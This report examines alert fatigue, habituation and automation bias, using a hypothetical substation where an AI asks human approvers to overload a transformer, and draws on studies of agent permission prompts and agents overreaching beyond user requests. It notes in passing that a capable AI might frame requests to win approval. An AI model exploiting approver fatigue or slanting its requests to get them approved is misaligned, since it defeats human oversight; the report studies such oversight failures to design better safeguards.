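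There are also signs of inattention. In a survey that the review cites, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them. In another study it cites, the override rate at one hospital rose from about half to about three-quarters over five years. Override rates have stayed high since then. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

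Alerts can be useful even when people override most of them, because the few per cent they heed may prevent serious mistakes. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported that alerts improved prescribing. But most of the studies failed the review's quality criteria. Only 13 were randomised trials, and only two of those clearly concealed in advance which group each participant would join. Of the other 56, only 12 allowed for seasonal changes, which can make an alert look effective if, for example, it is introduced just as winter infections end.

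The more rigorous studies gave less favourable results. Eight of the 13 randomised trials (62%) found an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies (89%). One of the eight, the Philadelphia trial of a nearly hard stop, ended early because the stop delayed treatment. Only 11 studies reported what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit. Bell and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results. Alerts probably improve some prescribing, but the size of the benefit and its effect on patients remain uncertain.

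### A test of overload against desensitisation

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to distinguish between two explanations for alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, where clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters, and the other is desensitisation, their term for habituation, where clinicians respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York City. Over that time, the clinicians saw about 1.27 million software reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

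The results for reminders supported a form of overload. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would therefore be expected to accept 14% at four. The drop would be similar if clinicians only had time to act on a fixed number of reminders. At 0.6 per visit, for example, they would accept 20% of three and 15% of four. In that case, an extra reminder would mostly take attention from another one.

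Each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a further 10% drop in acceptance. Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as repeated if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. They treated repeats as a sign of overload because they are probably uninformative. But this measure mixes all three causes, since a repeated reminder also adds to the volume and may resemble a false alarm. Once clinicians had overridden a reminder, they overrode it 88% of the time when it reappeared, perhaps out of habit or perhaps because their original reason still applied.

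Ancker and colleagues found no effect of workload itself, measured by the number of patients and visits per year. Those totals partly reflect whether someone works full time, so they are a poor guide to whether a clinician ignores more alerts on a busy afternoon. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple overload explanation. The researchers suspect an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many medicines they take.

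Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by checking whether acceptance of newly introduced reminders fell over time. Only six reminders had enough data, and only one showed an early peak followed by a drop. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and later in the season many patients had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. This is weak evidence against desensitisation. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped paying close attention to reminders in general before the new ones arrived. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

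The drug alerts provide little evidence about alarm fatigue because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance could hardly decline. Overall, the study moderately supports limiting how many messages arrive together, but it does not establish how much harm repetition does on its own.

### Removing, ranking and suppressing alarms

The simplest remedy is to remove alarms that nobody needs. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends starting with "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily, such as one that switches on and off because a tank level hovers around its threshold. If that isn't enough, a team of operators and engineers reviews every alarm to establish why it exists, what the operator should do about it and how urgent it is. The team can replay the past month or year of records to see how many alarms its changes would have prevented.

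It is harder to show that removing irrelevant alerts makes people pay more attention to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where the pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. If the pharmacists had been accepting 70 of every 1,000 alerts and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would still accept 70, now out of 500, and the override rate would be 86%. They would be interrupted less, which is useful, but they would not catch any more errors.

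People also disagree about which alarms are unnecessary. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, found that 24 kinds of alert made up 72% of the interaction alerts that doctors at a Dutch hospital overrode in a month. They asked 18 doctors and six pharmacists which of these the hospital could safely turn off. Most wanted to turn some off, but no alert got more than 13 of the 24 votes. Some respondents considered an alert superfluous because they knew the danger well or because their own department monitored it, but another department might do neither.

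The harm from turning off an alert is difficult to measure, because a missed danger then leaves no alert in the records. One study in van der Sijs's thesis looked for dangers among alerts that doctors had overridden, and found patients with a clinically relevant change in their heart's electrical activity. Frequent overrides are therefore a reason to review an alert, because they show that staff find it unhelpful, but they do not show that the danger is imaginary.

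Ranking alarms by priority keeps all the information and shows people what to read first. This works only if few alarms have a high priority, and at Milford Haven too many did. The low override rate for serious overdose alerts suggests that doctors respond to severity, although the rate may also be low because an overdose is easy to correct. When van der Sijs added the level of seriousness to alert texts, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. This could be sensible if they were skipping minor alerts, or harmful if they had stopped reading anything below the top level.

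During an alarm flood, software can hide alarms that follow from a known cause. When a pump stops, it might report the stopped pump and hide the low-flow and low-pressure alarms downstream. Operators can also shelve a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. Both methods risk hiding a separate fault that produces the same symptom, such as a leak downstream of the stopped pump. Careful designers therefore suppress an alarm only while its known cause persists, and never suppress one that calls for a different response.

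According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the Toledo refinery's new owner now analyses alarm floods daily and monthly, and lists every console that exceeded a set number of alarms in ten minutes. Staff review each entry, decide on a remedy and close the entry once the remedy is complete. The board accepted this as fulfilling its recommendation, which shows that the procedure exists but not yet that floods have become shorter.

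### A budget for exceedance requests

A request to overload a transformer may arrive during an alarm flood because the same fault can cause both. Suppose a neighbouring transformer fails at 17:48. Its load moves to the 100 MVA transformer, voltage and temperature alarms appear, and at 17:50 the AI asks to load that transformer to 115 MVA, with a deadline of 18:05. If ten alarms arrive every ten minutes, the approver receives 15 before the deadline, and handling them at 40 seconds each takes ten minutes. The remaining five minutes are enough for one request that needs three minutes of examination, but not for two, and at the Milford Haven alarm rate there would be no time for any.

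Even with refusal by default, a hurried approver may clear a request along with the alarms, or customers may lose power because nobody had three minutes to review it. An owner could limit both problems with a request budget, which caps how many requests the AI may send to one approver. The budget below is for a 12-hour shift.

| Part of the budget | Possible rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal load | At most six requests per approver in a shift | A guess, chosen to leave time to follow each overload |
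| Alarm flood | Above ten alarms in ten minutes, send requests to a duty engineer without alarm duties, until the rate drops below five | The thresholds come from alarm guidance, but diverting requests is an inference |
| Overloads in progress | At most two per approver at once | An inference from the limits on stale alarms, with a guessed number |
| Overruns | Review every breach of the budget and fix its cause | The Toledo refinery does this for alarms |

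The closest evidence for a limit on requests per shift is indirect. *Integrating clinical decision support systems* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than ten. The nurses assessed themselves at a single point in time, so the difference may have had other causes. An exceedance request takes far longer to judge than most alerts, so the suggested limit is lower.

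The budget has to apply to each approver, since no single substation would reach it. A control centre with 60 substations, each sending three requests a month, gets 180 requests a month, or three per shift on average. If half arrive on the three hottest evenings, the centre gets 30 on each. To stay within the budget on those evenings, it would need five approvers, or engineers would have to approve some of the overloads in advance.

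When the approver's request budget runs out, further requests should go to a reserve approver. If nobody is available, the request times out as usual. The controller that counts requests should not let the AI stay within the budget by combining ten overloads into one request, because the approver would then have to make ten decisions with a single button. The owner can test the budget before relying on it by replaying last summer's alarms together with the requests the AI would have sent, and checking how often both peaked in the same ten minutes.

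## Habituation and the reflexive yes

A request budget gives the approver time to read each request, but people can stop reading even messages that arrive only a few times a day. One reason is habituation, the weakening of a response through repetition. Another is habit, a learned action that a familiar situation triggers without a new decision, such as reaching for the light switch at home.

Habituation affects how much of an approval prompt a person takes in, and habit affects how they respond. Either can occur without the other. An operator can habituate to a message that needs no answer, and a person can notice something odd and still press the usual key, as Fleck and Mitroff thought their participants had done when they missed rare targets. When both occur, the approver recognises the box by its shape and clicks where the "approve" button always is, without considering the request.

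Suppose an approver has agreed to 40 overloads, each for about 45 minutes on a weekday evening. The 41st request looks the same, except that the controller now reports a stopped fan in the line about cooling. An approver who has habituated to the prompt may not notice that line, while one who approves out of habit may notice it half a second after clicking.

### Warnings in a brain scanner and on phones

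*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that followed the same people over days and weeks. Earlier research had mostly shown people many warnings in one laboratory session. In one such study from 2013, which the paper summarises, only 14% of people noticed at once that the text of a much-repeated dialogue box had changed. The paper explains habituation as a comparison with memory. The brain stores a model of a warning when it first appears, and if a later warning resembles the model, the person relies on the model and looks less closely at the screen.

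The first experiment put 15 people in a brain scanner for half an hour a day on five consecutive days, while a camera tracked their eyes. Every day they saw 40 computer security warnings four times each, for three seconds at a time, and rated their severity. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half rotated through four versions, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, including new ones every day, to distinguish habituation from tiredness.

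Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings repeated, and people's eyes stopped at fewer places on them. The average number of stops per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to about 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, it fell by about a quarter of a stop with each repetition, or roughly 0.76 by the fourth showing. About 0.37 of a stop, or half of that loss, came back overnight. Attention declined more slowly for warnings that changed their appearance, but it recovered no more overnight than it did for the others.

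A person can look less closely at a familiar warning and still recognise and obey it, so the second experiment measured behaviour. For three working weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to download and rank three apps a day from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. About a third of the 7,248 warnings they saw contained one of these.

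| Group | Apps with a forbidden permission refused at the start | Refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning always looked the same (55 students) | 87% | 55% |
| Warning kept changing its appearance (47 students) | 87% | 76% |

Nothing bad happened to students who accepted forbidden permissions, so the students may also have learned that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this cry-wolf explanation. It applies equally to both groups, so it cannot easily account for the 21-point gap between them. Either habituation or the cry-wolf effect could explain the 11-point fall among students whose warnings kept changing.

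These students' refusals dropped even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day. A control centre that handles 180 exceedance requests a month sends its approvers about three per shift, which is well within the suggested budget but not far below the students' rate. The students also had an easier task. They only had to spot one of four phrases they had memorised, and a third of their cases were bad. An approver has to judge a forecast and may see only one unsafe request in a hundred. However, an approver has more at stake than the students did, because a wrong approval can destroy a transformer.

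Changing the prompt is the remedy with the best evidence, but a control room should not copy the version used in the student experiments. Operators rely on red to mean danger and on movement to mean something new, and random changes in color or movement would weaken both signals. Software could instead compare each request with the last few that the approver granted and put the differences at the top, for example "one fan stopped" or "oil nine degrees warmer than on Tuesday". The experiments did not test this, since they varied only the prompt's appearance, but it would draw the approver's renewed attention to information that bears on the decision.

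A habit needs a different remedy, because people can still press the usual button without thinking after the box is redesigned. In a 2007 experiment that Vance and colleagues also summarise, people ignored fewer warnings in risky situations when the option buttons appeared in random positions. The original researchers attributed this to reduced habituation, but moving the buttons would also interrupt a habit. In a control room, however, moving them could make a hurried approver press the wrong button. Keeping the "approve" button inactive until the approver has opened the controller's readings would interrupt the habit without that risk, at least until opening the readings becomes part of the habit.

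The overnight recovery is a reason to give approvers time away from requests. If two people alternate weeks, each has a week for the memory of the prompt to fade. The scanner data cover only single nights, so the benefit of a longer break is a guess.

### The 1,053 testers

Consent prompts from AI agents are closer to exceedance requests than phone permissions are, because in both cases software asks to do something and a person has to judge it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor had recruited for a coding study. They used the company's programming agent in a purpose-built test environment, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the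 tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. An automated reviewer blocked far more of the same commands. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with habituation, but it accounts for few of the misses. If testers had kept refusing 17% of the time throughout, about 179 would have caught the command instead of 143. The other 874 would still have approved it, so most of the problem was present early on. Some testers may have already had a habit of approving after years of clicking through similar prompts. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing they did in a test environment mattered. Fatigue could also have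 caused part of the decline, since the testers who had answered the most prompts had also been working the longest.

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Plans appear less often than permission prompts, take longer to read, and concern what the user wants to achieve. The contrast suggests that users do not approve everything. But they can reject a plan they dislike without seeing any danger in it, and overall approval rates do not show how often people catch unsafe requests.

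Many users avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set a standing permission for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. People who have switched off the prompts can't approve them reflexively, so a low rate of reflexive approval among the remaining prompts would be weak evidence of safety.

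Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated reviewer the default in place of manual approval, so it had an interest in manual approval performing badly. The testers were working on an assigned task, not their own projects, and had nothing of their own to lose. Prompts also come much faster in coding than in plant operation. A programmer may answer 50 in an afternoon, while an approver at a single substation would need well over a year to see as many. The low rate at the start applies best to plant operation because it does not depend on dozens of prompts in quick succession.

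Another experiment from the same month had a much better outcome. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action refused these seven about 60% of the time. They also distinguished between the seven, with 88% allowing a phone call to the airport but only 21% allowing a public post saying that the user was travelling.

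These people may have refused so much more often than the testers because they saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts deserved a refusal. Some of the refusals may also have reflected personal preference, since many people would want $12 travel insurance.

One of Yan's results suggests that fewer prompts do not make people more careful. A second group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18. They approved 67% of the assistant's requests to overreach, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt. Part of this gap arises because people who chose "never" did not see the prompts they would have refused. But even with every automatic decision included, 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead in the group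 that set rules. Yan extended recruitment for that group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less secure. The cause is unclear, though people who have just written their own rules may feel that they have already dealt with the danger.

### What programmers say and what they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they decide on permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% of the 107 said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

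Interview participants described how this happens. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another found careful reading exhausting. A third said that with a three-hour deadline, he would read nothing, test the result and ship it. The first account fits habituation, while the second sounds like fatigue and the third like work pressure. All three would look the same in a log of approvals. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as a preference that software may act on in future.

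About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. That scrutiny should make a clearly dangerous command stand out, yet 86% of Anthropic's testers approved the one they were shown. The two groups are different people, and the survey's volunteers may care more than most about permissions. People can also easily believe they read carefully when nothing ever tests whether they do. An owner should not rely on approvers' own reports of how closely they look.

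*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of reviewers' records to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general.

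Yu and colleagues think reflexive habituation fits this pattern best. They concede that the agents' code may have improved, since the companies updated the agents during the year, and that they had no measure of its quality. Better code would earn more approvals and attract fewer comments. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which might reflect a growing backlog and does not resemble a quick reflex. An owner would want to investigate the change, but the study does not establish that the later approvals were wrong.

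A prompt can also contain too little information for reading it to help. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in agent products show only a bare command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains. Someone who approves such a prompt in a second may have correctly learned that reading it for ten more seconds would not help. In that case, redesigning the prompt's appearance would draw more attention to it without giving the user any more information.

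Before blaming the approver's inattention, the transformer's owner should check whether the prompt gives enough information to tell a safe request from an unsafe one. If an engineer with unlimited time could not tell them apart from that screen, varying the prompts or giving the approver more rest will not help.

### When people do heed warnings

Web browsers provide the best historical evidence that repeated warnings can still work. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million security warnings in May and June 2013. Some warned of malware (harmful software) or phishing (fake sites that steal passwords). Others appeared when the browser could not verify a site's certificate, the digital document that proves its identity.

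| Warning | Users who continued anyway | Clicks needed to continue | How often the danger was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, malware | 7.2% | 1 | Nearly always |
| Firefox, phishing | 9.1% | 1 | Nearly always |
| Chrome, phishing | 18.0% | 2 | Nearly always |
| Chrome, malware | 23.2% | 2 | Nearly always |
| Firefox, certificate | 33.0% | 3 | Often a false alarm |
| Chrome, certificate | 70.2% | 1 | Often a false alarm |

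People heeded five of the six warnings most of the time. Participants in earlier laboratory studies clicked through warnings far more often, partly because the warnings were older designs and partly because they felt safe in a laboratory. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them. The test setting may have influenced Anthropic's testers too.

The worst result, for Chrome's certificate warning, shows signs of habituation. The most common certificate error made up 56% of these warnings, and people clicked through it 82% of the time. Expired certificates made up 18%, and people clicked through those warnings 57% of the time. About half of the clicks through the most common error came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. But the most common error usually occurs on every visit to a site, whereas an expired certificate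 appears on a site that used to work, so people may have good reason to be surprised by it.

False alarms may also explain the gap between the two families of warning. A badly configured website triggers the same certificate warning as an attack, and *Where the Wild Warnings Are* reports that harmless causes produced hundreds of millions of warnings a month in Chrome. Click-through rates also depend on whether the browser remembers a user's decisions. Firefox stored a decision to trust a site, but Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who turned away from one suspicious site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite making the same judgements in both. An approver who grants the same harmless overload nine times inflates the approval rate in the same way.

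Requiring more clicks did not clearly deter people. Chrome's malware warning needed two clicks and Firefox's only one, yet Chrome's users continued more often. In Firefox's certificate warning, 84% of those who made the first two clicks also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then click as often as the software requires. This is a reason to doubt the common advice to add an "Are you sure?" prompt to important approvals. However, the browsers differed in other ways, and the study did not isolate the effect of the number of clicks.

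More people heeded Chrome's certificate warning after Google rewrote it in plain language with a clear recommended action. BizTech (2015) reports that the share rose from 37% to 62% in a field experiment. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) asked over 6,000 people why they had just obeyed or ignored a real warning. The reasons varied with the situation, and they found no single dominant failure such as habituation. People may not know when they have acted by reflex, so a survey could underestimate habituation. Still, repetition is only one possible reason that an approver keeps saying yes, along with false alarms, poor wording and sound reasons to continue.

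### One key on the Therac-25

Accidents in which people continued past a warning are not always good evidence of habituation, though they are often cited as examples of it. Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices* how the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. The accidents were never officially investigated, and most of what is known about them comes from the account that she and Clark Turner assembled from public documents.

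The machine could stop in two ways when it detected a problem. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset everything. After a "treatment pause", the operator could resume treatment by pressing the "P" key once, according to *The Operator Interface*, a part of Leveson and Turner's account. Pauses were common, with up to 40 on some days, and rarely had anything to do with the patient's safety. Data entry had also become habitual. Operators had complained that it took too long, so the manufacturer let them copy each correct value by pressing the return key.

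*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* describes an overdose at a hospital in Texas in 1986. The operator corrected one entry and pressed return several times to keep the rest. When the screen showed that the beam was ready, she started the treatment. The machine then shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. She pressed "P", and the patient received a second burst of radiation. He died about five months later.

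Both habituation and habit probably contributed. Dozens of harmless pauses a day would teach anyone to press "P". Her practised speed at the keyboard also helped to set off the software fault, which occurred only when an operator edited the entries within a few seconds. But even an attentive operator could reasonably have resumed the treatment. The sheet on the machine explained Malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error, the manual added nothing, and the display indicated that the patient had received much less radiation than prescribed. The first overdose had already happened before anyone had a decision to make.

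The case is therefore stronger evidence about the machine's messages than about its operators' attention. The machine classed a possible overdose as a minor interruption and gave operators the quickest possible way to continue. The substation equivalent would be showing the approver a "resume" button after a fan failure ends a grant early. A new request with new readings takes longer to answer and gives the approver a chance to learn why the first grant ended.

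### Train drivers and the warning horn

On Britain's railways, the Automatic Warning System sounds a horn in the cab as a train approaches a signal that requires the driver to slow down or stop. If the driver does not acknowledge the horn within a set time, the brakes come on, as RAIB (2023), Britain's rail accident investigator, explains. This default is safe because a train whose driver has collapsed will brake instead of carrying on past a red signal.

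The driver's acknowledgement, however, cancels the braking without any check that the train is slowing down. The horn also sounds the same for yellow (caution) and red signals. On a busy line, a driver may follow another train past a series of yellow signals, correctly pressing the button and continuing each time. That response is then well rehearsed when the driver reaches a red signal. Experienced British drivers have repeatedly acknowledged the warning and then passed a red signal.

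Investigators can seldom prove that a particular driver pressed the button without thinking. In 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit an express, killing 31 people, including the commuter train's driver. The warning system was working, and he had acknowledged the horn. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that the signal was hard to see and that low sun may have made it appear to show something other than red. The driver may have cancelled the warning without thinking, or he may have believed that the signal allowed him to go on.

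Queensland's railway in Australia uses a system of the same type. A train there passed a red signal in January 2018, and the driver survived. The railway's own investigation concluded that the driver had probably acknowledged the warning "unconsciously", according to *Design of the automatic warning system (AWS)* by the ATSB, the national investigator. The ATSB's *Automatic warning system alert limitations* identifies the potential for habituation and the lack of a more urgent alert for red signals as weaknesses. The ATSB accepted that redesigning the system to distinguish red from the other signals would be very difficult.

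Britain's main response was to add a second system, the Train Protection and Warning System, which does not depend on the driver's acknowledgement. It applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal fitted with the system or approaches one too fast. It serves the same purpose as the substation's hard limit. The older horn is still useful for drivers who have missed a signal, but nobody has to assume that a driver who presses the button has understood the warning.

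If approvers use the same gesture to grant routine and unusual overloads, they may approve the unusual ones out of habit. The controller could use a different screen and control for requests outside the range of earlier approvals. This would work only if such requests stayed rare. If the special screen appeared every hot evening, approvers would start approving those requests out of habit too.

### A confirmed mistake in Hawaii

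On 13 January 2018, a warning officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent an alert to phones across the state that a ballistic missile was on its way. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. Officials initially said that an employee had picked the wrong item from a menu, which would have made the false alert a typical case of careless clicking.

The US Federal Communications Commission investigated and gave a different explanation. A supervisor had begun an unannounced drill at the change of shift by playing a recorded message, which included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill." The officer chose the template for a real alert, and when the software asked whether he was sure he wanted to send it, he clicked "yes". He later said in a written statement that he had believed the attack was real. Other officers in the room had heard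 the word "exercise" and understood that it was a drill.

Psychologists distinguish slips from mistakes. In a slip, a person does something they didn't intend, such as choosing the live alert when they meant to choose the test. In a mistake, they do what they intended, but the intention is based on a false belief or a bad plan. The agency's first explanation described a slip, while the officer's statement described a mistake.

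A confirmation question can catch a slip because it gives people a second look at what they are about to do. Someone who had meant to send a test would have had a reason to answer "no", but the officer in Hawaii meant to send the alert. The more carefully he considered the question, the surer he might have been that lives depended on a quick "yes". He would have given the same answer even if the prompt had used a new colour and put the buttons in new places. His statement is the main evidence for what he believed, but his colleagues' accounts of the recording make his confusion plausible.

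People also tend to notice slips sooner than mistakes. A person who presses the wrong button often realises it at once, because the result is not what they wanted. A person who approves a request because of a false belief gets the result they intended, so they have nothing to notice until new information arrives. Being able to withdraw an approval therefore helps with a mistake only if someone later tells the approver that the belief was wrong.

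In the substation, an approver who means to refuse the overload but clicks "approve" has made a slip, which the question "Load this transformer to 115 MVA until 18:55?" may well catch. An approver who believes that every fan is running, when one stopped at noon, will read the same question carefully and still answer "yes". To catch that error, the prompt has to show the fact the approval depends on and its source, such as "Fans running: 5 of 6, measured by the controller at 17:49".

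## Deference to the AI's account of its own request

A request may lead the approver to believe wrongly that every fan is running. Suppose the AI predicts that the windings will stay below their trip temperature, but the prediction assumes full cooling. The approver reads the request and accepts the prediction without checking the fan readings. The mistake comes from trusting the request, not from fatigue or approving by reflex.

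Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without using other available evidence. Complacency, a closely related problem, is checking an automated system too rarely because it usually works. An operator who stops looking at the fan readings over a quiet summer has become complacent. If that operator then approves an overload while the screen shows a stopped fan, the decision shows automation bias.

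### When trust is justified

Trusting a reliable system is often correct, and approving a request that looks suspicious can be too. Suppose abnormal controller readings are as informative as the software flags in the earlier example, and only 7.5% of requests with an abnormal reading are unsafe. Approving is still better at the lower stakes (*U* = 5*D*), but the approver should refuse if a wrong approval could burn down the substation (*U* = 1,000*D*).

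An approver who weighs the reading would approve when the stakes are low and refuse when they are high, while one with automation bias would approve every time. Their records could look identical until the AI made a dangerous request, so frequent agreement with the AI is not by itself evidence of bias.

Alberdi (2009) cautions that complacency often seems to explain errors people make with computer aids when the real cause is more complicated. How people use a computer's help depends on the details of each decision, on their skills and on the computer's design. If an approver has to go through three screens to check a fan reading, telling them to be less complacent will do little to prevent errors.

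### One source for the request and the reasons

In many experiments on automation bias, a computer reports or diagnoses a problem. An exceedance request is harder to judge because the AI that proposes the overload also supplies the case for it, including the forecast, the predicted effect on the transformer and what will happen if the request is refused. One error can affect all of these. If the AI overcounts the working fans, it may ask for more load than the transformer can take, and it will use the same count to explain why the load is safe. A capable AI might also frame its requests to win approval.

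An explanation that would look equally convincing for safe and unsafe requests gives the approver no information about whether a request is safe. If 1% of requests are unsafe, the probability is still 1% after reading it. In the example above, an abnormal controller reading raises the probability to 7.5%, and a normal one lowers it to about 0.2%. Approvers therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's data and that would probably look different if the request were unsafe.

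### Students in simulated flights

The best-known experiments on automation bias used simulated flight tasks. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, describes one in which 80 students each completed eight flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, reported their position as they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges were always right.

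The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (errors of omission), while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (errors of commission), although the correct information was on the same screen. Those who felt the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

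Yet the students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, but students without it hardly ever made the errors it caused.

Skitka then examined whether people notice contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The scenario presented both reports together and stated how reliable each source was. The students showed no overall preference for the computer, and most followed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mostly because they fail to check the other evidence. If so, putting the controller's fan count beside the AI's prediction should help more than urging approvers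 to be sceptical. However, the students were only imagining the emergency and had no other tasks.

In another scenario, 61 students showed a preference for action. When a reactor's computer and its gauges disagreed about an emergency shutdown, the students tended to follow whichever one indicated a shutdown, and more so when leaving the reactor running might release radioactivity. An AI that asks to overload a transformer is also proposing an action to prevent harm, in this case a power cut. Approvers may lean towards granting the request for the same reason, especially if the prompt describes the power cut vividly and the risk to the transformer in technical terms.

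Training somewhat reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events. Skitka's team gave 144 students, working alone or in pairs, one of three kinds of training. Students told that they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions, and those told that they must check it followed 3.31. Those taught about both kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59, still more than two in five. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor having a second crew member made a measurable difference.

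In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias and explained both through attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one, because people attend less to whatever the machine seems to be handling. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice does not remove complacency and that training cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with Skitka's result, in which training reduced one kind of error without eliminating it. The review is another reason for a control room to send requests to someone who is not also dealing with alarms.

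### Experts and current AI systems

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues repeated the flight research with professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. When explaining their decisions, pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. After an accident, an approver might also sincerely recall a normal fan reading that the screen never showed, so investigators need a log of what the screen displayed.

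More recent findings are less consistent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected but not in four others. Five of those nine used online workers who had little knowledge of the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and little stake in it. Studies that gave experts a task from their own field found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. This is encouraging for approvers who know the equipment, although a count of studies does not show how large the effect is.

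In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. These switches corrected an error 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times.

The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so experts must have given in to wrong advice more often than that. Time pressure made the errors from these harmful switches more severe, but did not make the switches more frequent. An approver with two minutes instead of 15 might similarly approve a worse overload when they defer to the AI, without deferring more often.

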